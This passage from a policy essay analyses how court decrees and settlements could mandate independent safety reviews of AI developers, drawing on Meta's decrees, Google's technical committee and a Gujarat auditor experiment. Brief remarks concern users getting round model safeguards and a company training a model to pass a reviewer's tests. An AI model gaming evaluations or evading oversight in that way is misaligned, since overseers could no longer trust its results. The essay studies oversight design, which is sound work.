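Chapman and colleagues, at the Knight-Georgetown Institute and two partner organisations, studied nearly 100 past remedies, and their study is the closest thing to a drafting manual for technology cases. They recommend combining changes to a product's design, tools that help users avoid or report harm, and governance rules such as a senior compliance officer and an independent monitor. A safety review is a governance rule, and they advise against relying on such rules alone. A drafter who already knows that a feature is harmful should therefore ban it and keep the review for harms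 nobody has spotted yet.

They also leave out remedies that depend mainly on users' consent, because people who are constantly asked for permission stop thinking about the requests. For the same reason, a company should not be able to answer a reviewer's objection with a pop-up asking users to accept the risk.

The evidence for these remedies is weaker than their number suggests. The researchers read settlements and orders, interviewed some of the people involved, and discussed a draft with more than 60 experts over two days. These methods are good for learning which clauses exist and which ones practitioners trust. They cannot show whether a clause changed a company's behaviour, because the researchers did not compare companies with and without it. The experts came from attorneys general's offices, plaintiffs' law firms and technology research, and one partner organisation, Tech Justice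 Law, has represented people suing over chatbots, so the study is best read as advice from experienced people on the side that brings cases.

Drafters can also compare two recent court orders about harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram. After a trial, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta on August 6, 2026, to change the platforms. On August 26, a federal judge approved a consent decree that Meta had negotiated with more than two dozen states.

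### Which decisions the review covers

Most mandates call for a review before launch, which can be late for an AI developer. Employees may have already used the model for months to write code or handle company data, and a thief could copy it as soon as training ends. Decisions made during training, such as which behaviour to reward, may also be expensive to undo once the product is ready. These are good reasons to require a review before large training runs and before wide internal use.

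The main drawback is that developers run many small experiments, and reviewing every one would leave little time for the dangerous ones. A threshold based on the computing power a training run uses or the systems an internal model can reach would help, although a company could split its work to stay below it.

The law may also limit what a decree can require. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), which asked the court to approve the Meta decree, cites the principle that a decree should come within "the general scope of the case made by the pleadings". A lawsuit about harm to teenage users would only weakly support a review of how a developer uses its models internally. An enforcer who wants that review should include the risks of internal use in the complaint, or rely on a statute or contract.

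The mandate should define a launch by what changes for users, because the company chooses what to call a product. The invented Larch settlement, for example, could have covered "any change that lets the tutor do something new, reach a new group of pupils or use their data in a new way". The voice mode and the memory of past conversations would then both have needed a review. Many harmless changes would have needed one too, so the mandate should allow a short review for those.

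### Who classifies the risk

Someone then has to decide which launches get the short review. The product team knows the product and can decide quickly, but it also wants to launch. Reviewers have less reason to play down a risk, but they may know too little about the product and may delay launches.

One compromise is to let the product team propose a classification but treat the launch as high-risk until a reviewer agrees. New Mexico Courts' *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026) sets a similar default for age. If Meta believes a user is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat the user as under 18 until the user proves otherwise. A similar default for launches would give the product team a reason to supply good information promptly, because missing information would delay the launch. It would also delay some harmless launches, so the mandate should set reviewers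 a deadline for answering.

The same order requires a human to look at every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. The FTC's order against Meta has no such clause for product reviews, which is why the company could automate so many of them. A drafter who wants a person to make the decision has to write that requirement into the mandate. Even then, one employee could approve hundreds of launches a day without reading much, so the mandate should also limit each reviewer's caseload.

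### Whether the reviewer can stop a launch

Chapman and colleagues would let an independent monitor investigate, inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits, but their list of powers does not include holding back a launch. They cite a design code for children's AI that would let a company's executive leadership approve, delay or block launches, but those executives may be the people who most want to launch.

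A full veto is the clearest form of stop power, and product teams would have to take it seriously. But a reviewer with a veto gets blamed for a harmful launch and gets little credit for a useful one, so the reviewer may find it safest to block anything doubtful. A court may also hesitate to give an outsider control over a company's products.

A delaying veto might be easier to obtain than a full veto. The reviewer could hold a launch for up to, say, 30 days, and the chief executive could override the hold only by sending the enforcer a signed explanation before the launch. Most executives would be reluctant to sign one, and the enforcer would learn of the dispute while there was still time to act. An owner as determined as Elon Musk was at Twitter might sign anyway. For the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons, a full veto with a quick appeal to a judge seems worth the extra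 burden.

Either kind of veto needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which reviewers can examine afterwards. Otherwise the review could leave users exposed to a fault the company already knows how to repair.

### What the company loses while it is out of compliance

A penalty deters a company only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a new product would earn $2 million a day and a proper review takes 20 days. Skipping the review is then worth $40 million. If the enforcer discovers one skipped review in four, the penalty must exceed $160 million. At the FTC's current maximum, a single violation lasting 20 days would cost about $1.1 million.

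With a ban on further launches, modelled on Wells Fargo's growth cap, the enforcer does not have to estimate the gain from each violation. Someone still has to notice that the review has failed, but one discovery can be enough to trigger the ban.

Judges may find such a ban too harsh for one company in a competitive market. In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to make Meta impose heavy age checks on new users. He compared that to "potentially closing the factory" and expected such barriers to send users to other platforms. A narrower ban would have a better chance. Larch, for example, could be barred from giving pupils new functions but still be allowed to sell and repair the existing tutor.

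A mandate can also change how decision-makers are paid. Chapman and colleagues recommend that companies stop paying bonuses for the behaviour that caused the harm, and they point to settlements in which opioid manufacturers had to end pay tied to sales volume. The equivalent for a safety review would be to stop paying product managers bonuses for meeting a launch date. Such clauses rarely appear in public technology settlements, so there is little experience with them. A company could also keep rewarding fast launches through promotions, which are much harder to police.

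### Who may change the terms, and when they end

The New Mexico order lets Meta improve the required protections but not reduce or drop them without the state's written agreement or a court order. This one-way rule prevents gradual weakening. In AI, however, a required safety test may become useless within a year, and the company would still have to run it. The mandate could let the company replace a test once an outside assessor confirms in writing that the new one is at least as demanding.

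Enforcers also need a way to tighten the terms. The FTC's attempt to do so at Meta has led to three and a half years of argument over whether the agency or a judge has that power. Drafters can avoid much of this argument by specifying which body decides, what evidence it needs and how long it has to decide.

The remaining choice is whether the mandate ends on a fixed date or when the company proves it has made the required changes. Companies prefer a date because they can plan for it, and they may agree to tougher duties in return. Requiring proof worked better at Wells Fargo than a fixed term did at Boeing, but the proof can be hard to define, and an assessor paid for as long as the mandate lasts has a reason to keep finding problems.

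It seems best to combine a minimum term with a performance test. The mandate could run for at least three years and then continue until independent checks of a random sample of risky launches found, two years in a row, that at least 95% had received a full review and that the company had acted on the results. Police decrees use a similar threshold for compliance but count individual requirements. This mandate should count launches, because a company could otherwise score well by completing the easy paperwork. A fixed date for a judge to reconsider the whole arrangement would protect the company from endless supervision.

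### Meta's decree with the states

Meta's settlement was unusually large. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) put it at $17.1 billion. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives a possible total of about $18 billion, including a separate Texas agreement. Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years, and the money will fund online safety work for young people.

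About $5.3 billion of the money depends on what Meta's competitors do. According to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Meta said the states will receive that part only if YouTube and TikTok meet two conditions, including adopting similar safety features. This is an inventive way to address the worry that users will move to less careful rivals. It gives the states a large financial reason to press the rest of the industry, which Meta (2026) openly wants them to do. But neither this part nor the annual payments, which follow a fixed schedule, make Meta itself comply.

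Meta's compliance therefore depends mainly on the auditor and the courts. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes an independent auditor who has access to relevant data, systems, records and staff, reports to a bipartisan committee of state attorneys general, and publishes summaries. The auditor must assess how effective the safety features are as well as whether Meta has introduced them, which is much more useful than checking that a form exists.

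The auditor's access excludes legally privileged material, mostly confidential communications with lawyers. This limit is normal, but a company could route its most worrying research through its lawyers and then withhold the reports. Chapman and colleagues cite cases in which company lawyers told researchers to avoid certain topics. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a mandate can require the company to run specified tests and keep the results in an ordinary file that the auditor can read.

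Most of Meta's duties last ten years, and during that time only the governments and courts involved can enforce or modify them. The decree gives parents and users no new right to sue over a breach, although individuals and school districts keep the claims they already had.

The decree's supervision is a more useful model for a safety review than its duties are. The announced duties mostly concern particular features, such as daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off, night-time blocks and hidden "like" counts. Such specific duties are easy to check, and they are due within months, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). But a list of features cannot include everything Meta will invent in ten years, so a review of new products would have to cover the rest.

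### What New Mexico got from a trial

New Mexico won its case against Meta but received weaker supervision than the states that settled. According to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026), the state had asked for an independent monitor, but the order relies on Meta to report on its own compliance every six months. Those reports go on the public court record, and the judge can hold a hearing about them. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) describes the settlement's auditor as an enforcement power that New Mexico could not get.

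| | Decree with the states | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Negotiated settlement | Judge's decision after a trial |
| Money | $17.1 billion over ten years, part of it conditional on rivals | $567 million fund, on top of $375 million in penalties |
| Who checks compliance | An independent auditor, with a committee of six attorneys general | Meta, in public reports twice a year |
| Length | Ten years for most duties | Five years |
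| Limit on teenagers' use | Daily limits that teenagers cannot turn off | 90 hours a month |

The explanation is probably that a company can agree to more in a settlement than a court could impose in a judgment. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed a consent decree to provide broader relief than a court could have ordered after a trial. A judge has to justify each order by the law and the harm proved at trial. The state's expert proposed a 15-year programme, but Judge Biedscheid limited it to five years because a longer one would have paid to treat harms that did not yet exist. He left features such as infinite scroll to legislators, partly because of free-speech law. He adopted Meta's own proposals on age checks, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

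A company that loses at trial may also appeal. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during its appeal, so Meta cannot use up the term in litigation. This clause is worth copying. But PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal and has no deadline for introducing the new measures. A drafter should therefore combine the pause with a start date for each duty.

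The order does cover Meta's AI chatbots. The company must prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with them, and must stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a minor. The judge was unimpressed by Meta's surprise that teenagers had not used the chatbots as intended, because the company had argued at length that teenagers get round its other safeguards. A safety review should assume that people will not always use a product as its designers hope, and should test for likely misuse as well as intended use.

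It is too early to know which text will work better. The states' decree looks stronger on paper, but Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports that nearly every state attorney general was asking Congress for more protection two months later. Court approval adds little evidence either way. The judge approved the settlement on the day the parties announced it, and she had to find it fair, reasonable and consistent with the law, which is a much lower standard than finding that its auditor will succeed.

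### When a court will end or loosen a decree

A company that wants relief from a federal decree can ask the judge for it under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies when the company has done what the judgment required, or when enforcing it is no longer fair.

In *Rufo* (1992), the Supreme Court set a two-step test for whether fairness requires modifying a consent decree. The party asking for relief must show a significant change in the facts or the law, and then propose a modification suitably tailored to that change. Boston officials had promised single cells in a new jail, but the number of prisoners grew faster than expected and the sheriff wanted to put two in a cell. The Court told the lower courts to reconsider the request under the new test. It added that a party should not ordinarily get relief because of events it expected when it signed the decree.

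An AI company may later argue that its technology has changed beyond recognition. That argument will be weaker if the decree records that both sides expect frequent new models, new abilities and much faster development. The drafter can then write duties that fit those changes.

Court approval protects a mandate better from an enforcer's change of mind than from a new federal law. If Congress made one of the required duties illegal, the court would have to modify the decree. If Congress legalised the conduct the decree was meant to prevent, the company would have a good argument for ending the decree.

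*Horne v. Flores* (2009), a case about Arizona's funding for pupils learning English, made some court orders easier to end. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that judges should ask whether the state was still breaking federal law, not only whether it had carried out the original order. If the state had found a lasting solution by other means, continued enforcement would be improper. The majority worried that long-running orders let former officials and federal judges limit the choices of newly elected officials.

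Companies have no voters, so that worry does not apply to them. Before *Rufo*, the leading case on corporate decrees was *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932), which required a "clear showing of grievous wrong" before a court would change a decree. Courts no longer apply such a strict standard everywhere, but a developer that signed a decree should still expect to find it harder to change than a school system would. The underlying question in *Horne* is still a fair one for companies. If a company replaced its review committee with something that caught dangerous launches more often, it would make little sense to insist on the committee.

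Congress went much further for prisons. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, officials can ask a judge to end an order on prison conditions two years after it began, and again a year after each refusal. The judge must end it unless there is a current violation of federal rights and the order is the narrowest, least intrusive way to correct it. If the judge has not ruled within 30 days, the order stops applying until the judge rules, though the judge can extend that deadline by up to 60 days for good cause.

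The Act puts the burden of proof on the people who want supervision to continue, and they may have to meet it again every year. That prevents orders from lasting through inertia. But it also means an order that works can look unnecessary, because it has stopped the violations that would justify keeping it. The Act does not apply to companies, but Congress could write a similar one for technology decrees. Drafters should make sure reviewers record the dangerous launches they changed, since that record would be the best evidence that the company still needs supervision.

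### The federal withdrawals of 2025

Enforcers can also lose interest without any change in the law. In 2025 the federal government scaled back several kinds of supervision, mostly for reasons largely unrelated to whether the organisations had improved.

On May 12, 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors in a memo to require a monitor only when the expected benefits outweighed the costs. They were to consider how likely the company was to reoffend, whether another regulator already oversaw it, and how good its own controls were. He also called for fee limits and approved budgets for monitors. He argued that monitors who go beyond their task burden companies without reducing crime. The department had already begun ending monitorships early, including those at the commodity trader Glencore, which had admitted bribery and price manipulation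 in 2022.

Nine days later, the department moved to drop its cases against the police departments of Louisville and Minneapolis. Both cities had agreed to consent decrees, but no judge had approved them. The department also closed investigations of six other police forces and withdrew its findings against them. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the department's Civil Rights Division, argued that the decrees took control of policing away from local communities and that the earlier investigations had relied on flawed methods and incomplete data.

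The FTC then reversed the Rytr order in December. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the case as a commissioner in 2024. He objected that although people could use Rytr's tool to write fake reviews, the FTC had not shown that the company itself deceived anyone.

Some of these reasons deserve weight. Monitors are expensive, and the best study of them found no clear benefit after they left. A regulator should also be able to correct a case that it thinks was legally wrong. But when the argument is about legal theory or local control, whether supervision continues doesn't depend on whether the company has improved. An AI developer under an order from a single federal agency therefore has some reason to wait for the next election before spending much on its review.

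### Keeping a mandate alive when an enforcer leaves

The Louisville and Minneapolis cases show why a drafter should get a judge's approval quickly. Because no judge had entered those decrees, the Justice Department could abandon them by dropping its lawsuits. Once a court has entered a decree, it can end early only if the judge agrees. But judges rarely investigate on their own, so if neither side complains, a decree can remain in force with nobody enforcing it.

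A second enforcer can help keep a mandate in force if the first withdraws. Minneapolis had also signed a court-enforceable agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, and that agreement, with its own independent evaluator, stayed in place after the federal case ended. Louisville had no state agreement and adopted a voluntary plan. In Chicago, the Justice Department found serious police misconduct in January 2017, but the new administration did not seek a decree. The Illinois Attorney General sued that August and obtained one in 2019, over federal objections.

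These examples show that a second enforcer can keep a mandate legally in force, but not that it can keep a review effective. Several enforcers can also give conflicting instructions, or each assume that another is watching. The committee in the Meta decree is a sensible answer, because the company deals with one body whose members come from both political parties, and an election in one state would not remove them all.

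Enforcers need money as well as authority. Chapman and colleagues note that the 1998 tobacco settlement set aside more than $50 million for the National Association of Attorneys General to oversee compliance. A fund that the company pays into upfront is safer than a yearly budget that a new administration can cut.

Private rights to sue offer the most independence from politics, because users who suffer harm still have an interest in the case after an election. But users usually cannot sue to enforce a mandate unless it explicitly allows them to. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court observed that people who are not parties to a consent decree cannot enforce it, even if it was meant to help them. A broad right to sue could produce many lawsuits over small breaches, and employees might write less candidly in a review if any plaintiff could demand the file. Most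 users also cannot see whether a review took place.

A limited right would keep much of the benefit. The mandate could allow a few named organisations, such as a children's charity or a consumer group, to ask the court to order a missing review, but not to claim damages. They would need the assessor's public summaries to know when to act. Cincinnati's community groups had a similar position as parties to their own settlement with the police, though nobody has shown that this is why the city's reforms lasted.

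If a drafter can get only one of these protections besides court approval, a second public enforcer is probably the best choice. It can demand documents and employ specialists, whom most private groups cannot afford. A private right matters most where every available public enforcer answers to the same politicians.

Ownership can change too. The usual phrase "successors and assigns" covers a buyer who takes over the company, but it may not cover a parent company that launches products under its own name, as the uncertainty over xAI shows. An AI mandate should be tied to the models, and could bind any business that controls, develops or sells a covered one. It could also require the company to notify every enforcer 60 days before a sale or reorganisation, and the buyer to accept the duties in writing before the deal closes. Bankruptcy would remain a weak point because American courts can let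 a buyer take assets free of many earlier claims. Enforcers would have to appear in the bankruptcy court and ask for the duties to continue.

A public offering normally leaves the same legal entity in place, and the mandate with it. The mandate is more at risk in the reorganisation beforehand, when a company may create a new parent or move its models to another subsidiary. New shareholders may also press for faster launches, but they can sue a listed company that misleads them about a serious compliance problem. A mandate could use this liability by requiring the company to describe the review, and any launch that went ahead over a reviewer's objection, in its prospectus and annual reports.

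## Choosing, paying and equipping the reviewer

A mandate can give a reviewer strong powers, but the reviewer may be too dependent or too poorly equipped to use them. The drafter therefore has to decide who selects the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see and who reads the report. The best evidence on selection and pay comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### The auditors in Gujarat

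In 1996, the High Court in the state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and reported to the state regulator. The court's safeguards included limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory and letting the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

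Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives. They took all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
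- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

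Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the problem was mostly the old system's incentives. Replacing a few dishonest auditors would not have fixed it.

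The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual variation in readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for those far over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. Repeat measurements do little if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. The second-year results suggest that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but they did not test it on a separate, randomly chosen group.

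Checking even a modest share of readings can be a serious threat to an auditor who falsifies them. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 89% chance that at least one of them will be checked.

An enforcer could copy most of this for AI, but the accuracy bonus would be risky. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar results, but two teams testing the same model may disagree in good faith because one tried harder to make it misbehave. If reviewers earned more by matching the second team, they might stick to standard tests and stop looking for unfamiliar dangers. An enforcer would do better to use the second team to find what the first missed. The experiment also depended on a regulator that punished polluters, and honest reports might have changed little without one.

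### Who selects the reviewer

When prosecutors require a monitor, the company usually nominates about three candidates and prosecutors accept or reject them. This veto keeps out obviously unsuitable people, but a monitor who hopes for nominations from other companies has a reason to avoid seeming harsh. An assessor under an FTC order has even closer ties to the company. The company hires the assessor, subject to the agency's approval, and may rehire it for the next two-year assessment.

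A third model is a standing technical committee. A court created one in 2002 to oversee Microsoft after the company lost a monopoly case. Microsoft chose one expert, the governments suing it chose another, and those two experts chose a third.

US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) used a larger version in its final judgment against Google, which had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose two more by majority vote. Google can object to a candidate only over expertise or independence, so it cannot veto somebody for being strict. To remove a serving member, it has to convince the judge that the member has not done the job diligently and consistently with the judgment's purposes. Google's own nominee may want to please it, because Google alone decides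 whether to seek another term for that person, but the nominee is only one of five members.

Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that the committee's chair, Tammy Savage, is a former Microsoft executive. The other members are a former AOL executive, a Cornell economist whom Google chose, a Yale economist and computer scientist, and the technology chief of a legal services company, who worked at Microsoft until 2015. The judgment bars anyone who worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before appointment, so older ties do not disqualify a candidate. An AI committee would probably need a similar compromise.

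An enforcer could also keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign them at random, as in Gujarat. This would work best if many companies were under review. With only one or two mandates in force, the enforcer should choose the reviewer directly.

Whoever chooses the reviewer should consider the individuals as well as the firm. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, if their team had less experience or training, if everyone on the team was male, and if the factory rather than its customer paid for the audit. These are correlations, and a returning auditor might, for instance, find fewer violations because the factory had fixed them. But together with the Gujarat results they make a good case for changing the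 people on a review team every few years, with some overlap so that new members can learn the company's systems from those who stay.

### Who pays

Companies usually pay for their own reviews, since taxpayers have no obvious reason to. Who pays matters less than whether the company can use the money to influence the reviewer.

Google pays for its committee, including any staff and consultants, but it has little control over the payments. Failing to pay promptly violates the judgment. If Google thinks a bill is too high, it has to have a neutral party hold the disputed amount in escrow and then prove to the judge that the bill is unreasonable. It normally pays the committee's legal costs for that dispute even if it wins.

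Despite these rules, the parties disagreed about pay. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026) reports that the governments wanted full-time members with pay comparable to senior Silicon Valley executives'. Google wanted part-time members with pay closer to that of the expert witnesses in the case. It also proposed one-year terms, arguing that most of the work would come in the first year. Judge Amit Mehta asked whether that would mean negotiating pay again within months.

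Google's argument has some merit, because a committee with a large permanent budget may look for work to justify it. But annual renewal would have let the company bargain regularly with its reviewers. It is safer for the mandate to fix the reviewer's budget for several years and let a judge cut it if the work shrinks. The company could pay each year's money into a fund that the enforcer controls.

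### What the reviewer may see

An assessor can be independent and well paid and still examine the wrong thing. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, made this criticism of FTC orders in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), noting that they usually called for "assessments", which are much weaker than what most people think of as an audit. Management could set the standards and supply much of the evidence, as Facebook's did for PwC's report on the company.

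Meta's 2020 order requires the assessor to look for evidence beyond management's statements, and the first report found significant gaps. That does not prove the new wording led to those findings, but an assessor who must look for evidence is more likely to find problems.

Technical committees have gone further by examining the product itself. Microsoft's committee could read the company's source code. It also tested the technical documents that Microsoft had to license to rivals, and kept finding errors in them. Parts of the judgment, due to expire in 2007, stayed in force until 2011 while Microsoft fixed the documents. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes that committee as instrumental in the case and recommends testing compliance methods before anyone adopts them. Its contributors include an employee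 of DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that could gain from strict enforcement, but Microsoft's case supports the advice.

Google's committee has similar powers. It can interview any employee "without restraint or interference", copy documents, inspect buildings, and study the company's source code and algorithms. It may also have reasonable access to any system that Google's staff can use.

### Who reads the report

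The Google committee reports to the governments that brought the case, every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. If it suspects that Google is breaking the judgment or trying to evade it, it must tell them immediately. This is much better than the arrangement at X, which keeps its later assessments unless the FTC asks for them.

The public sees much less, because the committee's reports are confidential and its members may not make public statements about its work. If the governments lost interest, the members could not object publicly. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states will publish summaries, which seems a better model for a safety review. Chapman and colleagues would add a public archive of company documents and legal protection for independent researchers.

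| | Monitor from a company's list | Assessor under an FTC order | Google's technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The company nominates and prosecutors approve | The company, with FTC approval | Both sides, then the members themselves; the judge appoints |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company, under rules that the judge enforces |
| What the reviewer sees | Whatever the agreement allows, usually documents and staff | Evidence about the company's programme; often management's statements under older orders | Staff, documents, systems and source code |
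| Who reads the report | Prosecutors and usually the company | The FTC, sometimes only on request | The governments that sued |

A company will also want to see what other people have told the reviewer. Google asked for automatic access, through its lawyers, to all third-party information that the committee had considered in forming a recommendation. Judge Mehta had already said at a hearing that he wanted committee members to be "not deterred by disclosure concerns", according to a filing by the US Department of Justice. His *Order* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), issued on May 29, limited automatic access to the information that the committee had relied on for the important parts of its advice, because he thought wider access might discourage outsiders from speaking openly. Google can still request more and object in court.

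Employees of an AI company would have even more reason to hold back, since their managers could identify and punish them. The mandate should let them speak to the reviewer in confidence. Under Judge Mehta's order, a third party who doesn't answer a request to share its information more widely loses the right to object. That rule is fair to a business with lawyers, but the mandate should not copy it for employees, who might be too frightened to reply.

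The company should be able to correct errors in a draft and mark genuine secrets, but the enforcer should receive the reviewer's own version with the company's comments attached. Voluntary testing does not always work this way. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text in return for giving METR more sensitive access than usual. Readers had no way to check whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

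A committee can also be wrong, or at least fail to persuade the other side. MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026) describes a separate committee that oversees Google's app store. The committee accepted Google's plan to list rival app stores on a page apart from the normal search results. Epic Games, which had sued Google, argued that the committee's reasons conflicted with the trial evidence. Epic could take this to the judge because it knew what the committee had decided and why. Chatbot users would need someone who has similar information and can take objections to a judge.

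### How the Google committee has started

Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays*, sees an advantage in the American arrangement because the committee and the governments lead in implementing the judgment, whereas under the EU's Digital Markets Act Google first decides how it will comply. But the committee took a long time to start working.

The judgment came on December 5, 2025, and the judge appointed the first three members on January 21. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the two sides and the new members negotiated contracts on pay, confidentiality and protection from lawsuits until the end of March, and the members became fully engaged on March 30, nearly four months after the judgment. They then had to create a legal entity, hire staff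 and find two more members, who joined in May.

In early May, the committee still could not study Google's source code because the access agreement was unfinished. Google had sent its first draft in mid-April. It had also gone more than a month without answering a request for advice on security standards and an interview with a knowledgeable employee, but it produced a first set of documents within four days of a formal demand. This is the governments' account. Some delay was inevitable with a new organisation, and Judge Mehta had allowed for a year of preparation when he set a six-year term.

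The arguments continued through the summer. The judge thought Google deserved more information about the committee but feared a "battle royale", according to May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026). By August, the parties were still discussing how far Google would cover staff for legal claims, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Google has complained that the governments want measures beyond the judgment, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports. The committee has impressive powers, but nobody yet knows how well it catches violations.

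An AI developer could release several models in the time it took to fill the five seats. Whoever drafts a mandate should therefore attach finished contracts to it, covering pay, confidentiality, legal protection and model access. The enforcer could also name a temporary reviewer, and major launches could be delayed until that person has access, which would give the company a reason to settle the paperwork quickly.

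### What an AI reviewer needs

The clause that gives Google's committee access to any system its staff can use would suit an AI mandate well. It would cover unreleased models and models the company uses only internally, and the drafter wouldn't have to guess their names.

The reviewer should be able to test a model with and without its safeguards. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked on one request, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that testers who can only send a model questions will miss problems. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internal workings and to documents about how the developer built and deployed it.

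To review a model used inside the company, the reviewer needs to know which company systems it can reach and what it may do there without a person's approval. Incident logs should include near misses and warnings that staff overrode. The reviewer should choose which incidents to examine, since a company asked for typical ones may leave out the worst. The reviewer can then interview engineers to check whether the logs are complete.

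The more computing power a reviewer has, the rarer the faults it can find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a reviewer who can run 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of never seeing it, while one who can run 3,000 has about a 5% chance. If the model had millions of users, the fault would appear every day. The mandate should tie the reviewer's computing budget to what the company spends on its own safety tests, because a fixed sum would soon be out of date.

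Time before release can be just as scarce. The Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that staff and outside groups recently had only days to test new models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Automation may make testing for familiar risks more efficient, but people still need time to investigate surprising results. The review period should begin when the reviewer has full access to a nearly final model, and any major change should extend it.

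Reviewers also need protection from dismissal and, if they are outsiders, from losing access. A company that cannot fire a reviewer could still close the reviewer's account or move a helpful engineer to another project. Only the enforcer or a judge should be able to remove a reviewer, and any launch under review should wait while the reviewer's access is interrupted. Employees who act as reviewers need similar protection for their jobs and budgets.

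### Secrets, security and scarce experts

AI companies have good reasons to worry about giving reviewers this much access. Their methods are valuable, and a copy of an advanced model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A careless reviewer, or one whose laptop has been hacked, would make theft easier.

These worries should affect how the reviewer gets access more than whether it gets access. Google's committee members have to sign confidentiality agreements and write a security plan, which the governments must approve and Google can challenge. An AI reviewer could work on the company's premises and computers, and would seldom need to take away a copy of the model. But the company could then watch the tests and train the model to pass them, so the reviewer should keep some tests secret until the last moment and store the results where product teams cannot read them. One or two members with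 security clearance could look at a few especially sensitive details on behalf of the others.

The shortage of independent experts is harder to solve. Under the judgment, members and staff of the Google committee cannot work for Google or a competitor for a year after they leave. In August, the parties asked the judge to approve a list of competitors that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI. A departing employee could ask for an exception. Still, the list covers many of the most attractive employers for a young AI researcher, so the rule could deter good people from applying.

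The enforcer could use the company's money to pay reviewers during that year. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the better-paid scheme than it could use, although qualified pollution auditors were much easier to find than people who understand advanced AI. Many tasks in a safety review don't require someone from an AI developer. A child psychologist can judge a chatbot's answers to a distressed teenager, and an experienced investigator can read incident logs. The team would need only a few specialists in the models. Specialists with recent ties to the company could explain how its systems work, while colleagues without such ties decided what to report.

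## Laws that make AI developers follow their own safety frameworks

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to many large developers, whereas a monitor or technical committee usually oversees one company under one order. Under all three, a developer has to follow a safety framework that it writes itself. The framework describes how the developer tests its models and what it will do at each level of risk.

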